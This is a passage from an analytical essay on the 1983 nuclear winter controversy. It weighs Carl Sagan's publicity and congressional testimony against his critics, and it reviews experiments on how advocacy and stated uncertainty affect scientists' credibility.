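- April 1983: About 100 scientists examined the TTAPS work at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public-relations firm, Porter Novelli.
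- August 1983: An internal study at the Livermore laboratory also found severe cooling.
- 30 October 1983: Sagan announced nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers.
- 31 October 1983: The two-day conference opened in Washington.
- 8 December 1983: Kennedy and Hatfield hosted their forum in the Senate.
- 23 December 1983: *Science* published the TTAPS paper and the biologists' companion paper.
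- About a week later: *Foreign Affairs* published Sagan's policy article.
- 11 July 1984: Sagan began his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee.

The public therefore had the conclusion 54 days before outsiders could read the paper. More than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, and Martin puts the circulation at 30 million. The cover read, "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" By the time the paper appeared, senators had held their forum, and two of its Soviet speakers had been on NBC's *Today* show, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

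A professional firm managed the publicity. In *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), Howard Maccabee, a physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering who had led a civil defence group, drew on an interview that the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, gave to a newsletter for science writers. Porter said the campaign had cost $100,000 and had sought coverage in outlets such as *Parade* and the *Phil Donahue Show*. He thought the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983 had helped, because reporters came back from the island with little to write about.

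Seitz put the firm's retainer at $80,000 and claimed that the campaign spent more on video and advertising in the 1984 fiscal year than on the science. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because existing software could do the calculation, as Seitz himself pointed out, and cheap science can still be good. Crichton objected that the publicity came before the formal papers, which he called "the way products are sold". He said the papers came "months later", although the gap was less than two months.

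Kerry Emanuel, a respected meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Nature* that nuclear winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity" (Emanuel 1986, *Towards a scientific exercise*). He was commenting on another team's paper and gave three reasons: results had appeared in popular publications before peer review, researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, and their global models were highly approximate.

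Smithsonian magazine reports that Sagan went to the public first because he wanted to reach people, including Reagan administration officials, who thought a nuclear war could be won or at least survived, and because he did not expect science alone to persuade them. He also gave his co-authors some political protection. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Sagan got its director, who was afraid of antagonising the administration, to drop his objections. Sagan said in late 1983 that the group had delayed publication because it thought peer review was essential.

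In March 1986 *Scientists on nuclear winter*, in The Christian Science Monitor, replied to a column that had repeated Emanuel's complaint almost word for word. It pointed out that scientists, including some from the American weapons laboratories, had reviewed the SCOPE report extensively at a workshop at the University of Essex in 1985. This is a good defence of SCOPE, but not of the *Parade* article, which had appeared two years earlier.

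The complaint about timing is therefore fair for the autumn of 1983, when reporters and senators heard a conclusion that independent scientists could not check. It is weak against the July 1984 testimony, because by then the paper had been in print for more than six months and the administration had prepared an answer. The timing also cannot show whether the predicted temperatures were wrong.

### What the reviewers saw

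Sagan answered the charge of haste mainly by pointing to the meeting of April 1983, but Seitz gave a much less flattering account of it. The organisers taped the meeting, but Sagan repeatedly refused to release a transcript. The organisers said they had kept the press out to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure. Seitz wrote that Sagan then sent questionnaires to the nearly 100 participants and edited the replies down to about two dozen favourable quotations. Most of the participants Seitz interviewed described neither a cordial reception nor a consensus. According to Kosta Tsipis of MIT, one Soviet scientist told the group, "You're playing with toys."

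Without the transcript, nobody who wasn't at the meeting can tell which account is more accurate. Seitz chose his quotations too, gathering scathing remarks from famous physicists. Richard Feynman did not think the group knew what it was talking about, and Freeman Dyson called the paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science". The remarks show that eminent people disliked the work, but none of them identifies an error. Crichton repeated several of them 17 years later, so his lecture adds little independent evidence.

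MacCracken, the Livermore modeller, provides better evidence that the review worked. Martin reports MacCracken's account that the draft had a baseline war of 10,000 megatons. After receiving comments, the group corrected a twofold error in the density of the smoke and also reduced the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same. This means that the correction made a war of any given size look worse, and the group then chose a smaller war. A sceptic might still find it suspicious that the baseline moved by just enough to preserve the result. Outsiders could not see this exchange, which is the drawback of a closed review.

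The Livermore study of August 1983, which found cooling of up to 30 °C, is a more useful check because a weapons laboratory had nothing to gain from a theory that called for fewer weapons. It is good evidence that the TTAPS group's politics did not produce its temperatures. But any such study has to assume a mass of smoke, which was the weakest step in the argument, so agreement on the cooling left that step unchecked. The study was also internal, so it could not reassure anyone who had only read *Parade*.

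Sagan also tended to treat reviews as endorsements. When the National Research Council published its report in December 1984, he took it as support for TTAPS. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the Council's committee, corrected him in a letter to The New York Times, which Maccabee quotes. Katz wrote that the report emphasised "the very large uncertainties" in every calculation, and that the problem "does not need partisans claiming that it is settled". Both men had a point, since the report called severe effects clearly possible but endorsed no specific temperature.

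Dyson explained why more physicists did not speak up: "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" His remark suggests another reason Proxmire had trouble finding an independent scientist to testify against the theory. If scientists feared for their reputations, their silence was weak evidence that they agreed with it.

Crichton went further and concluded that a catchy name and an aggressive campaign had ensured that "nobody will dare to criticize the science". But the leading journals *Nature* and *Science* both carried strong dissent within two years of the announcement. *Nature* published Teller's doubts in August 1984, Emanuel's commentary and, as Crichton himself noted, repeated criticism from its editor, John Maddox. *Science* printed Singer's objections in 1985 among several letters about TTAPS, according to bleu255's *1985 Science Letter On a "Nuclear Winter"*. Some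 critics may still have kept quiet in 1983 and early 1984.

### A simple model and a large policy

Seitz mocked the TTAPS planet as a "bone-dry billiard ball" with constant sunlight at a third of its normal strength, under a cloud of soot ten miles thick that appeared from nowhere. His description is accurate, but the authors had disclosed these simplifications in their paper, which included the rough correction for the oceans. They also wrote that the model predicted short-term effects in small areas poorly and could not predict changes in weather, as Smithsonian magazine notes. Martin makes the more telling criticism that the abstract and tables showed the extreme results for land, while the qualifications were in the text, where most readers and commentators missed them.

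Crichton attacked the method itself, comparing it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations that might send signals by multiplying quantities that nobody knows. He argued that an expression that can take any value means nothing. Seitz similarly compared the model's assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all have to come up heads.

The coin-toss comparison is misleading because one tail spoils a run of heads, while one wrong input only makes a calculated temperature too high or too low. Crichton's version of the criticism is stronger. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, 1986) found that the published estimates for each factor varied so widely that a modeller could predict either minor or massive climate effects. Researchers can, however, measure the fuel in a city, unlike the number of alien civilisations.

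How far the answer can go wrong depends on whether the errors lean the same way. Suppose four numbers go into the mass of smoke, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of

2^√4 = 4

If all four are too high, the product is too high by a factor of

2^4 = 16

Seitz alleged that the TTAPS group had leaned toward the worst case for dozens of its numbers. He was right about the 100-megaton war, but the evidence does not support him on the baseline war. TTAPS estimated about 225 Tg of smoke for the baseline, while the National Research Council's committee, which preferred middling values, got 180 Tg for a somewhat larger war. The comparison is not fully independent, because Turco and Toon sat on that committee, and later estimates ranged from 20 to 290 Tg, which puts the TTAPS figure toward the high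 end. But a chain of worst-case guesses would have produced a much bigger gap between the TTAPS and committee estimates.

Seitz also objected that Sagan had tied a demand for dramatic cuts in nuclear weapons to such an uncertain calculation. Some supporters of arms control shared this objection. George Rathjens of MIT, who chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science" to the public in his memory. Seitz quotes Gore, whose plan for reducing missiles Sagan had discussed in his article, as telling a symposium that the theory was "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine".

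Scientists are entitled to recommend policies, and Sagan put his in an article subtitled "some policy implications". Weinberger also drew conclusions from the same uncertain science when he promoted missile defence. Sagan's recommendation of deep cuts in nuclear arsenals was not itself an overclaim, but he went too far when he suggested that governments could use the science to determine how deep the cuts should be.

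Martin thought the two sides were trying to prove different things. Sagan and the biologists wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, so they concentrated on bad cases. The biologists said so, writing that decision-makers should know the consequences of the wars most likely to cause long-term effects. The critics wanted the most likely outcome, so they counted every uncertainty against the theory. Both aims are legitimate, but listeners need to know whether an estimate describes a bad case or the most likely one. Martin also noted that the critics had built no models of their own, so nobody could test their assumptions in the same way.

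The critics made misleading comparisons too. Maccabee argued that the Tambora eruption had refuted TTAPS because it put some 200 million tons of particles into the stratosphere and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by less than a degree. That mass is similar to the smoke in the baseline war, but volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, while soot absorbs it. In a 2011 letter to *Nature*, Seitz contrasted the −25 °C of the original study with Robock's projection of single-digit cooling. But Robock's figure was for a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs, while the original study's was for a full-scale war between the superpowers. For that larger war, Robock's group had found summer cooling of more than 20 °C over large parts of North America and Eurasia.

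### The 100-megaton war

The critics' best example is the threshold of perhaps 100 megatons in the TTAPS abstract. It came from the one city scenario for which the group had raised the inputs. By May 1985 Maccabee had noticed two of the changes and written that the group had doubled the burnable material "unaccountably".

Martin adds that readers often took the scenario to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities, when it involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of cities of just the right size. He thought a 100-megaton attack on realistic military targets would burn few cities and probably cause little cooling. Seitz quotes Sagan describing a war of that size as "a pure tactical war, in Europe, say". That description does not match the scenario, which put every explosion over a city centre. In a tactical war, armies would fire at troops, airfields and supply lines, some of which would be near towns.

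The choice of scenarios also made the theory look more robust than it was. Martin observed that the group's war scenarios differed enormously in megatons but produced fairly constant amounts of soot, so the predicted cooling barely changed. Scenarios with widely different amounts of soot would have shown readers how much the cooling depended on the targets. Ehrlich, summarising the agreement between the group's scenarios, called the predictions "quite robust".

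Part of the defence comes from Maccabee's own figures. He estimated that about 2,000 warheads exploded over cities in the baseline war, compared with 1,000 in the city war. The two wars differed fiftyfold in megatons but only about twofold in explosions over cities, which makes their comparable amounts of smoke less surprising.

The general idea behind the scenario has also lasted: few researchers now doubt that smoke depends more on which places burn than on total yield. Toon's team later estimated that 1.5 megatons on Indian and Pakistani cities could send up to 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere. At that rate, which the laboratories dispute, 100 megatons would produce more than 300 Tg if there were enough equally dense city to burn. TTAPS was right about the general idea in 1983, but it went beyond its evidence by turning one run with raised inputs into a threshold and putting it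 in the abstract, the part most people read.

### The July 1984 testimony, claim by claim

Sagan's testimony to the Joint Economic Committee is a better test of the charge than the *Parade* article, because he was addressing lawmakers and the paper had already appeared. The table compares each of his main claims with the evidence available that summer and the evidence now.

| Claim | Evidence in July 1984 | How firmly he put it | Evidence now |
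|---|---|---|---|
| A baseline war would cool continental interiors by over 30 °C | TTAPS model of a planet without seas; its authors' own correction gave 21 to 25 °C | As a result, without the correction | With 150 Tg of soot, 20 °C or more in interiors, and over 30 °C in parts of Eurasia; whether a war would make that much soot is in dispute |
| 100 megatons on city centres would bring temperatures below −20 °C | One run with raised inputs | As a result, on the same footing as the baseline | Small yields on cities could make a great deal of soot, but no agreed estimate exists |
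| An attack on silos alone would cool land by 6 to 8 °C | Estimates of dust from old weapons tests, uncertain by about a factor of ten for the finest dust; no fires included | As the mild case | Little retested, since modern studies concentrate on soot |
| Recovery might take a decade | No long calculation; the TTAPS run covered 300 days | As a possibility | In two models of a superpower war, the world is still colder than normal after ten years |
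| The Southern Hemisphere would not escape | Reasoning about winds, and a Soviet model Sagan called very crude | Firmly, though he expected milder effects there | Soot spreads south over some months in the models, but several southern countries might still feed themselves |
| The threshold was between a few hundred and a few thousand weapons | A rough estimate of the smoke or dust needed; no run had located a threshold | As a wide range, taking for granted that a threshold existed | Harm grows with the soot, and no sharp threshold has appeared; 100 small bombs might be enough to do serious harm |
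| Human extinction could not be excluded | The biologists' judgement about a 10,000-megaton war | Cautiously | Modellers consider it very unlikely, but expect billions of deaths from famine if 150 Tg of soot reaches the stratosphere |

The clearest overclaim is the first, because Sagan's own paper contained a better estimate than the one he gave the committee. Some modern models show cooling of more than 30 °C in parts of Eurasia, which doesn't justify his number because nobody had those results in 1984. Sagan made the error worse by calling his figures conservative. Even the corrected amount of cooling would have been disastrous for farming, so he gained very little by leaving it out.

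Sagan also overclaimed about a war on cities by presenting an extreme case and a moderate one as if they were equally likely. His figure for an attack on silos was fair, and he even left out all fires, but it did not support his conclusion that such an attack would be suicide for the attacker.

Some of Sagan's other claims were reasonable when he made them, though later research revised them. The biologists had written that they could not exclude human extinction, and Sagan reported this accurately. Within two years Thompson and Schneider judged the probability vanishingly low, but that does not make his earlier statement an overclaim. His broad claim that smoke could cause severe cold deep inside continents was not an overclaim either, and the Livermore study also supported it.

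The charge is partly fair when applied to Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter. He gave a wide range, which acknowledged that he did not know the number, but he had no good evidence that effects were minor below some point and grew quickly above it. Anyone who took the range as a safety limit would have been misled, and may have underestimated the danger. The range started at a few hundred weapons, but if the severe estimates for a war between India and Pakistan are right, 100 small ones could cause years of poor harvests.

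Sagan's claims about recovery time and ozone also proved too mild, at least in modern models. In *Foreign Affairs* he described a recovery in months to a few years. Later simulations of a superpower war show a much slower recovery, closer to the decade he mentioned to the committee. That testimony went beyond the calculations available at the time, and its agreement with later ones owed more to luck or good intuition than to evidence. He expected the explosions themselves to damage the ozone layer, mostly in very large wars, but in modern models soot destroys ozone even after a small war.

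Sagan was more careful about extinction before the committee than he had been in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Seitz, the article also took the biologists' comparison with the end of the dinosaurs from a passage missing from the version *Science* printed. Their paper was still in press when Sagan wrote, so he was probably quoting a draft. *Smithsonian* magazine later credited TTAPS with the biologists' statement that extinction "cannot be excluded", but TTAPS warned only of a serious threat to human survivors.

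Ehrlich was much less careful than Sagan. Maccabee quotes him as saying at the Washington conference that there was "simply no question" about the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size, and that there was no need to wait for more research. TTAPS had called its results necessarily imprecise. When a questioner reminded him that scientists had wrongly predicted nothing would grow in Hiroshima for 75 years, Ehrlich answered that the new findings were "extremely robust" and came from the consensus of a very large group.

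Some critics also claimed more than the evidence supported. In 1986 Seitz wrote that nuclear winter had been "laid to rest" and that the worst effects had shrunk to temperatures warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach. Yet in his own essay he reported Schneider's estimate that July temperatures in the middle of the United States would be somewhat above 50 °F (10 °C), which is colder than a normal winter in Palm Beach. The models of that year covered only the first weeks after a war and could not show how long the cold would last. Seitz therefore had no more evidence for declaring the theory dead than Sagan had for declaring it demonstrated. Government planners kept taking the theory seriously. A 1988 interagency study, published by the National Security Archive, projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

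### The Kuwait forecast

In 1991 Sagan made a forecast that could be checked against events. As the war over Kuwait began, he and Singer argued on the ABC programme *Nightline* about what would happen if Iraqi forces set fire to the country's oil wells. Crichton, giving the critics' version, says that Sagan predicted a "year without a summer" like the one after Tambora, with danger to crops around the world, and thought it likely enough that "it should affect the war plans".

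The Iraqis set the wells on fire, but summer came as usual around the world. Singer recalls that the smoke rained out after a few days. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his own mistakes. He wrote that it was dark at noon around the Persian Gulf and that temperatures there fell by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia was spared.

Sagan's forecast went beyond the evidence available when he made it. Malone's group had already found that small amounts of smoke wash out quickly, and the Kuwaiti wells released far less smoke than the 170 Tg in the group's main simulations, and released it over months. Sagan could have predicted a dark and chilly Gulf with some confidence, but he had much less reason to expect failed harvests on other continents.

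The Kuwait oil fires tested only part of the theory of nuclear winter, because each plume was small and started low. Their smoke did not reach the stratosphere, which shows that being black is not enough to make smoke rise that high. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires contained much less soot and did reach the stratosphere, but it had started far higher.

The Kuwaiti smoke is therefore weak evidence about a burning city, whose fire might push smoke far higher in the first few hours. But it is a reason not to simply assume that city smoke will reach the stratosphere. It also counts against Sagan's judgement as a forecaster, because he applied a mechanism that might work at one scale to a much smaller one without saying how uncertain that step was. Critics could fairly ask whether he had done the same in 1983.

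Singer's own prediction has fared no better so far. He argued that nuclear explosions would inject water vapour into the stratosphere, forming thin clouds that would trap heat and cause a strong initial warming, or "nuclear summer". One of Cheung and colleagues' simulations produced a slightly warm first summer, but the warmth came from heated soot, not clouds.

### Schneider's double bind

Stephen Schneider, who had helped to predict the deep freeze and then to revise the prediction, gave the best-known account of the pressure on scientists who warn the public in a 1989 *Discover* interview about global warming. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat. But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disaster, and for that they need public support and news coverage, which push them to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about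 their doubts. He said no formula could solve this "double ethical bind." Each scientist had to choose a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

Critics often quoted the passage without that last remark, which made it look like permission to mislead. Schneider meant to describe a temptation. He advised scientists to use images that convey both the danger and the uncertainty, and to back up short public statements with longer ones that give the full caveats.

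Sagan followed some of this advice. The *Foreign Affairs* article and the *Science* paper contained many caveats, and a determined reader of *Parade* could find them. But members of Congress do not usually read a speaker's footnotes, so a witness who knows of a correction has to state it aloud.

Schneider's account also makes the choice look harder than it sometimes is. If Sagan had told the committee that interiors would probably cool by 10 to 25 °C, and that they might cool by much less if the fires made little smoke, he would have matched the range the National Research Council gave five months later. The low end of that range would still have ruined harvests. A witness in that position can be fully honest without weakening the warning much. The choice is hard when the honest version is much less alarming than the simple one, as it was for Kuwait, where the honest forecast would have been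 local darkness and a small chance of something worse.

Careful wording may not reach the public. Seitz noted that the National Research Council's committee kept the phrase "nuclear winter" out of its 193-page report, but the press release opened with "Nuclear Winter...'Clear Possibility'". Schneider also saw CBS simplify his own revision into a survivable "nuclear fall".

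## What the episode cost and what it achieved

Sagan's critics think his overstatements discredited the warning. Robock and his colleagues think the warning worked, and titled their 2023 paper *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*. Both views depend heavily on the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause because the Cold War was ending while scientists were still revising the theory.

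### Why the research stopped

Scouras and colleagues, who reviewed the literature for a Johns Hopkins laboratory in 2024, count eleven first-wave studies that followed the smoke from its release to its effect on the climate. More than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia worked on them.

The review attributes the long halt in publication that began in 1994 mainly to the end of the Cold War. Once leaders and the public thought a large war unlikely, agencies moved their grants to problems that seemed more pressing. The lesser causes were that the proposed remedies looked impractical, scientists had mixed science with politics, and the uncertainties were hard to reduce.

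This ranking fits the halt better than the earlier decline, which was over by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. By 1987 the National Research Council and SCOPE had published their large reviews, and some of the main open questions, such as how much fuel a city holds, needed fieldwork more than another climate model. The count may also exaggerate the drop, because it leaves out papers on a single step, such as the smoke from burning buildings.

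The end of the Cold War also explains less of the government's lack of interest after about 2000. India and Pakistan were enlarging their arsenals, North Korea built nuclear weapons and China later began a rapid build-up, yet interest barely recovered. Scouras and colleagues think the September 2001 attacks and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq drew attention away from most nuclear questions other than terrorism.

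It is hard to say how much Sagan is to blame for the decline. According to the review, the politics around nuclear winter gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the science. But officials who disliked the remedy could have found another, and Weinberger kept the strategy even though he accepted the basic mechanism. Mixing science with politics is also different from overclaiming. Sagan would have met much the same resistance if he had given Congress his own corrected temperatures and still asked for a 90 percent cut in the arsenals.

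Scouras and colleagues worked from published studies, policy papers and declassified reports. They offered their explanations as hypotheses and used informed judgement to rank them by importance. They do not identify any official who withdrew money because Sagan had exaggerated.

### The hearings that Congress did not hold

Scouras and colleagues found no hearings on the studies published since 2007, whereas Congress held several between 1982 and 1985. One reason may be that members had less to decide. In the 1980s they were debating a weapons freeze, the MX missile and missile defence, and Sagan's threshold bore on all of them. A study of a war between India and Pakistan is not as directly connected to an American weapons budget.

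The government may also have a strategic reason to keep quiet. If Washington publicised the danger, its adversaries might conclude that it was too afraid of the consequences to use its own weapons, which would weaken deterrence. A government that took nuclear winter very seriously could therefore act much the same in public as one that had dismissed it. The review covers only public information, so it cannot rule out classified work.

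Funding sources changed too. In the 1980s most of the money came from government bodies such as the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. The first studies of a war between India and Pakistan used National Science Foundation grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later money came from a disarmament task force in the Swiss foreign ministry, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, while the nuclear weapons agency paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies. Researchers who depend on funders that favour disarmament are easier to accuse of bias, which was already the complaint against Sagan.

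### Sagan's own standing

The National Academy of Sciences rejected Sagan for membership in 1992. Its elections are confidential, so individual members' reasons are unknown. Nuclear winter and his failed Kuwait forecast of the year before may have counted against him.

Sagan's fame, which predated the nuclear winter debate, is another explanation. By 1983 he had presented the television series *Cosmos*, won a Pulitzer Prize and been parodied by Johnny Carson. Smithsonian magazine reports that some scientists resented him for using his celebrity to campaign. Members may also have judged his research on its merits. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who knew all the TTAPS scientists, wrote that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to their paper.

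Working on nuclear winter did not ruin careers. Crutzen, whose paper with Birks started the research, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone. The National Academy of Sciences gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal in 1994, two years after refusing him membership. If nuclear winter hurt him, it was more likely because he was its spokesman than because he studied it.

He also gave up research time. In the early 1980s he told colleagues planning the Galileo space probe that he would do little on it for a year or so because he was putting most of his energy into "saving the world from nuclear holocaust".

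### The use of nuclear winter against climate scientists

In 1984 a small group of hawkish physicists and astronomers founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that supported Reagan's missile defence programme. According to Smithsonian magazine, the institute pressed news outlets to "balance" articles critical of missile defence with favourable opinions, and later used the same tactics on climate change, as did its successor, the CO2 Coalition. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that the missile defence lobby attacked Sagan first and then science in general.

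More careful testimony would probably not have prevented this. If even a modest nuclear war could wreck the climate, a defence that let some warheads through would be of little use, so the institute's supporters had reason to oppose Sagan whatever his figures. Oreskes and Conway point out that campaigners used similar personal attacks against Rachel Carson, who had warned about pesticides.

Overclaiming gave at least one sceptic material to use against climate science. Crichton's 2003 lecture moved from nuclear winter to global warming, and the Kuwait forecast gave him an example that anyone could check. But this is not evidence that the lecture persuaded anyone who would otherwise have trusted climate scientists.

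The attacks may also have made some scientists too cautious. The climate scientist Michael Mann has written that such tactics lead his colleagues to emphasise best-case scenarios, and others worry that this makes the problem sound less urgent than it is.

### The research that Congress ordered

The episode's clearest achievement was in research and official attention. After receiving Weinberger's report, Congress asked for another in 1986. It also passed a foreign relations law for 1986 and 1987 that required the United States to hold talks with the Soviet Union about jointly studying the effects of nuclear war, an idea Perle had rejected in March 1985.

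Some of this work would have happened without Sagan. The House held its 1982 hearing in response to the paper by Crutzen and Birks. The government was already paying for research on the atmospheric effects of nuclear war, including the National Research Council's study, before the public heard of TTAPS. The publicity more plausibly explains why the topic reached the Senate and the secretary of defense within 18 months.

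The reports did not change the strategy. Scouras and colleagues conclude that the debate changed few minds and had "essentially no policy impact". Reagan even used the science to justify missile defence.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the arms cuts

Reagan discussed nuclear winter in a February 1985 interview with The New York Times, where he recalled the volcanic eruption that had brought snow in summer and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do. But he had already said in April 1982, a year and a half before TTAPS, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so nuclear winter may have reinforced that belief but can't have created it.

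The archives show that Reagan's staff paid attention to nuclear winter. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Winter or the Effects Of a Nuclear War* (2021), a guide to its files, lists four folders titled "Nuclear Winter" among the papers of George Keyworth, the White House science adviser. The National Security Council's directorate for European and Soviet affairs kept three more. The folder titles don't show what anyone concluded, and the library may still be withholding some of the contents. The directorate may have kept its own files because it was concerned about propaganda as well as interested in the climate.

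The evidence from the Soviet side is more direct but came late. Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, according to Smithsonian magazine, which drew on a biography of Sagan. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that Soviet and American models of a nuclear winter had been a strong stimulus to act. Some scientists around him also knew the work, including Velikhov, who had spoken at the Senate forum in 1983.

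Gorbachev knew his own motives best, but he was not a disinterested witness to them. In 1988 he was negotiating with Reagan, and praising a famous American scientist was good diplomacy. By 2000 he was explaining his own place in history. He also had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a weak economy and the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Earlier, Gouré had told Congress that the only policy lesson Soviet sources drew from nuclear winter was that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign of a change in Soviet doctrine or civil defence.

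The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces banned ground-launched missiles according to their range, and the START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Neither was designed to reduce smoke. If nuclear winter had guided the negotiators, they might have set limits near Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads or restricted attacks on cities. Fear of nuclear winter could still have made leaders more willing to negotiate, which a treaty's text would not show.

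The world's stock of warheads peaked in the mid-1980s, soon after the theory appeared, and by 2017 it had fallen to about a quarter of its 1980s size. Scouras and colleagues called it "particularly speculative" to name nuclear winter as a major factor in the decline, and found no definitive evidence of a significant effect. It is plausible that the theory contributed, mostly because of Gorbachev's statements, but nobody can measure how much. The documents therefore don't establish that fear of nuclear winter helped save the world.

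### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Experiments can separate the effect of advocacy from everything else happening in the 1980s. John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues published the best-known one in 2017. As Jacobs reports in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional expert, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts under his name. The posts ranged from plain facts about carbon dioxide to calls for a specific policy. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and most of the posts had no significant effect on trust in climate scientists generally.

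Advocacy may still do harm despite the lack of significant effects. Six equal groups would have had about 200 people each, enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. The study could easily have missed a smaller loss.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, asked 2,453 Americans about scientists who wrote on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Advocating a controversial solution made scientists less credible when they wrote on flu and more credible when they wrote on severe weather. For this study, the table below gives regression coefficients from its *Correction* (2019), which fixed data errors without changing the overall interpretation.

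Two studies from 2026 had different results. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues gave Dutch readers either a neutral article about replacing garden tiles with plants or one that advocated it. Readers of the advocating article found the scientist more credible, particularly in his care for society. That article also admitted uncertainty and mentioned that the scientist had removed his own tiles, so the advocacy alone may not explain the gain.

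Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first experiment, participants rated an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians slightly less competent than the other scientist. In the second, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains, and average confidence in that scientist's findings was 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 8.2 for a scientist who only taught and did research. Each person saw both profiles, which may have increased the difference.

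Party politics did the most damage. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Among Trump supporters, 23 percent of those who were told asked for *Nature*'s articles on vaccines, compared with 37 percent of those who were not. The message had little effect on opinions of the candidates.

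| Study | Participants | What the scientist or journal did | Change in credibility or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues (2017) | 1,235 | Posted facts, a general call to act or a specific policy | Lower only for new nuclear plants |
| Beall and colleagues | 2,453 | Backed a controversial solution | −0.38 for flu, +0.26 for severe weather, −0.01 for climate change |
| Van Sebille and colleagues | 996 | Urged people to replace garden tiles with plants | Higher, but no more readers felt called to act |
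| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | 491 | Joined rallies and wrote to politicians | Competence lower by 0.15 standard deviations |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | 636 | Took part in civil disobedience | Credibility lower by 0.54 and trust in the field by 0.25 standard deviations |
| Zhang | 4,260 | Endorsed a presidential candidate | Among Trump supporters, trust in the journal lower by 0.63 to 0.85 and in scientists by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations |

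Sagan's case is closest to those in the table where advocacy most reduced a scientist's credibility. He asked for a specific, contested policy, and he had helped write the arms control section of President Carter's farewell address. An audience that already disliked his politics might have discounted him even if he had recommended nothing. In The Conversation, one of Kotcher's colleagues wrote that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated a policy.

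### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Schneider had worried that a scientist who listed every doubt would lose the public's attention. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a related fear, that admitting doubt makes people trust a number and its source less. In its four experiments, 4,249 people read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a note that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined results in standard deviations.

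| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range around a central figure | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| An explicit statement without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague admission of uncertainty reduced it more. In one experiment, a range without a central figure lowered trust in the number, but the same range around a central figure did not. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment, with 1,531 readers, and found no significant loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians.

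Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. A second experiment with 2,309 people in Britain found a similarly small effect for projections of future deaths. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary study, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw one number.

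These results suggest that a witness who gave the National Research Council's cooling range of 10 to 25 °C would have lost little of the public's trust, and that one who said "nobody knows" might have lost more. The comparison is weaker for some nuclear winter estimates, however, because their ranges were much wider. The widest range that van der Bles and colleagues used, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000 people, spans a factor of about 13. Levi and Rothman's estimates of smoke, from 4 to 318 Tg, span a factor of about 80, and a listener might reasonably conclude that such a range contains very little information.

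### What the experiments leave out

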